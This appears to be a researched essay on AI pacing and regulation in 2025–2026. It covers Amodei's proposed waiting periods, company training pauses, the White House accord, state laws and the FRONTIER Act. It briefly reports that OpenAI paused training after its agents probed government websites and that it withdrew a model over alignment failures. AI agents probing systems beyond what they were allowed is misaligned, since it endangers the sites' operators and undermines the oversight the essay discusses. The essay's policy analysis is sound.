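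Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November, after elections that gave the Democrats control of the next Congress. In it, he asks for a law with five elements, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The law would also limit how quickly AI can improve AI and how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

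Amodei suggests limiting AI self-improvement with a waiting period before companies may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. He would like the period to last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself, with an exception for safety research.

A waiting period slows AI development proportionally more as development gets faster. Suppose a new model needs 90 days to help produce the next one. A 14-day wait makes that 104 days, and a 75-day wait makes it 165. If better AI then cut the 90 days to 10, development would go nine times as fast without a wait, about four times as fast with the 14-day wait, and less than twice as fast with the 75-day wait. But a company could weaken this effect if it kept using its previous model during the wait, or released many improvements too small to trigger it.

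Critics disagree about who should be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes the risks worse but doesn't want the industry to police itself, especially if the winning company leads it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei plans how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out small ones. Amodei agrees with Karpf that nobody should rely on self-regulation. He answers Le Pogam less fully, though he wants a defined administrative process for any decision to block a model.

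Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a pause infeasible because authoritarian states might build AI first, and undesirable because of AI's benefits. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether he would still oppose a pause if every country joined it. This is the right question because concern about a race with China is no reason to refuse a pause that China has joined.

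### What the companies did

Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites. It also withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what Mowshowitz calls alignment failures. It released a smaller model the next day and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

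Anthropic's main pause has been to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a security incident. By then it had found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei estimates.

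These were real burdens for the companies, but there is little sign that they slowed the industry. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. ETV Bharat noted that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still working on the assessment in which it found that Anthropic's own pace had doubled.

Outside checks have also been weaker than Amodei described. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators have not received the full access an employee has, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models, which measures how well they predict text, and suggested that the industry track its pace with this measure (Mowshowitz). Any company can calculate perplexity, but it describes models before reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. A company could therefore keep to a limit on perplexity and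 still speed up.

### The White House accord and its limits

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, and it encouraged the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, which they had been nervous about doing. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

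The accord was a real but limited change from Vance's speech in Paris. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Trump said AI was "almost completely good" with some bad elements, and promised to oppose any "globalist regulation". He told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia. He regards safety as an engineering problem that the companies will solve, though Mowshowitz observes that Huang becomes strict when asked to imagine that they can't. In 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, partly because of its lighter regulation. He accepts the race as a reason for fewer rules but not for limits on selling chips to China, which he opposes. Huang left Nvidia in November over a scandal, and Trump intervened to reinstate him after the stock market fell (Mowshowitz).

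### State laws and the fight over replacing them

The United States has no federal law, so states have written the binding rules. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

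SB 53 has made companies put their plans in writing, but they can decide how much those plans commit them to. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and keeps another as its real policy.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. They attached the ban to a budget bill, which, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains, needed only 51 votes in the Senate instead of the usual 60. Supporters said that differing state laws would hold America back in its race with China. CSMaP's *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating* replied that states test ideas before Congress adopts them, as dozens had done with laws against fake intimate images. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in an article covered by The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to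 1, with nearly all Republicans voting to remove it despite the argument about China.

The Trump administration then sought a federal law to replace the state ones, and in March 2026 it sent Congress a four-page framework. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026) points out that the next president can revoke an executive order but not a statute. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports. According to Obernolte's office, it would also replace differing state rules on catastrophic risk with a single national standard. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

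The next Congress will probably try again. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted for an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if the rules slow development, but voters rarely rank AI among their top concerns. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's latest proposals got a chilly response outside his company.

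### How to tell whether an account influenced a policy

A policy that follows an argument may have had other causes, so timing alone is weak evidence that the argument influenced it. Copied details are stronger evidence. Biden's executive order and California's SB 53 both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, a fairly arbitrary figure, so the state law probably preserves part of the order, which Trump revoked. Officials' own explanations also help, although politicians choose reasons that sound good.

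There is decent evidence that the danger argument reached the British government in 2023. In April, the investor Ian Hogarth wrote an article calling for a slower race to "God-like AI", and in June the government chose him to lead its AI taskforce. But officials started paying attention because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which anyone could try, and not because of any disaster. Company executives also had private access to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation.

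The American order is similar. Biden's aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. The government asked for safety tests and reports rather than the pause that the letter's signatories wanted, and leading companies had already promised that July to do much of this testing and reporting voluntarily. This suggests that the new products and the warnings put AI on the agenda, while the companies had more influence over what governments did about it. It doesn't show that Sunak or Biden would have done nothing without the letters.

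Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state laws before Trahan joined him in sponsoring the FRONTIER Act. According to LawAI, Trahan said she changed her mind because of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos and its cybersecurity capabilities. Steidler (2026) reports in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* that Anthropic had told the government about Mythos on 7 April and called it too dangerous for public release. This was a demonstration of what AI could do, not an accident, and it came from a company that wants regulation, so it is hard to separate the incident from the lobbying.

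The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the bill's main provisions. It happened less than two weeks before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, but *Congress moves at tech pace* records that they had published the draft about seven weeks before. The attack may have made them hurry. Obernolte wanted to override state laws before Mythos, and many technology companies shared that aim. Trahan's account is good evidence about her own vote, but it doesn't show who proposed the audits and incident reports. If those were already in Obernolte's drafts before 7 April, Mythos won him a co-sponsor without changing much of the text.
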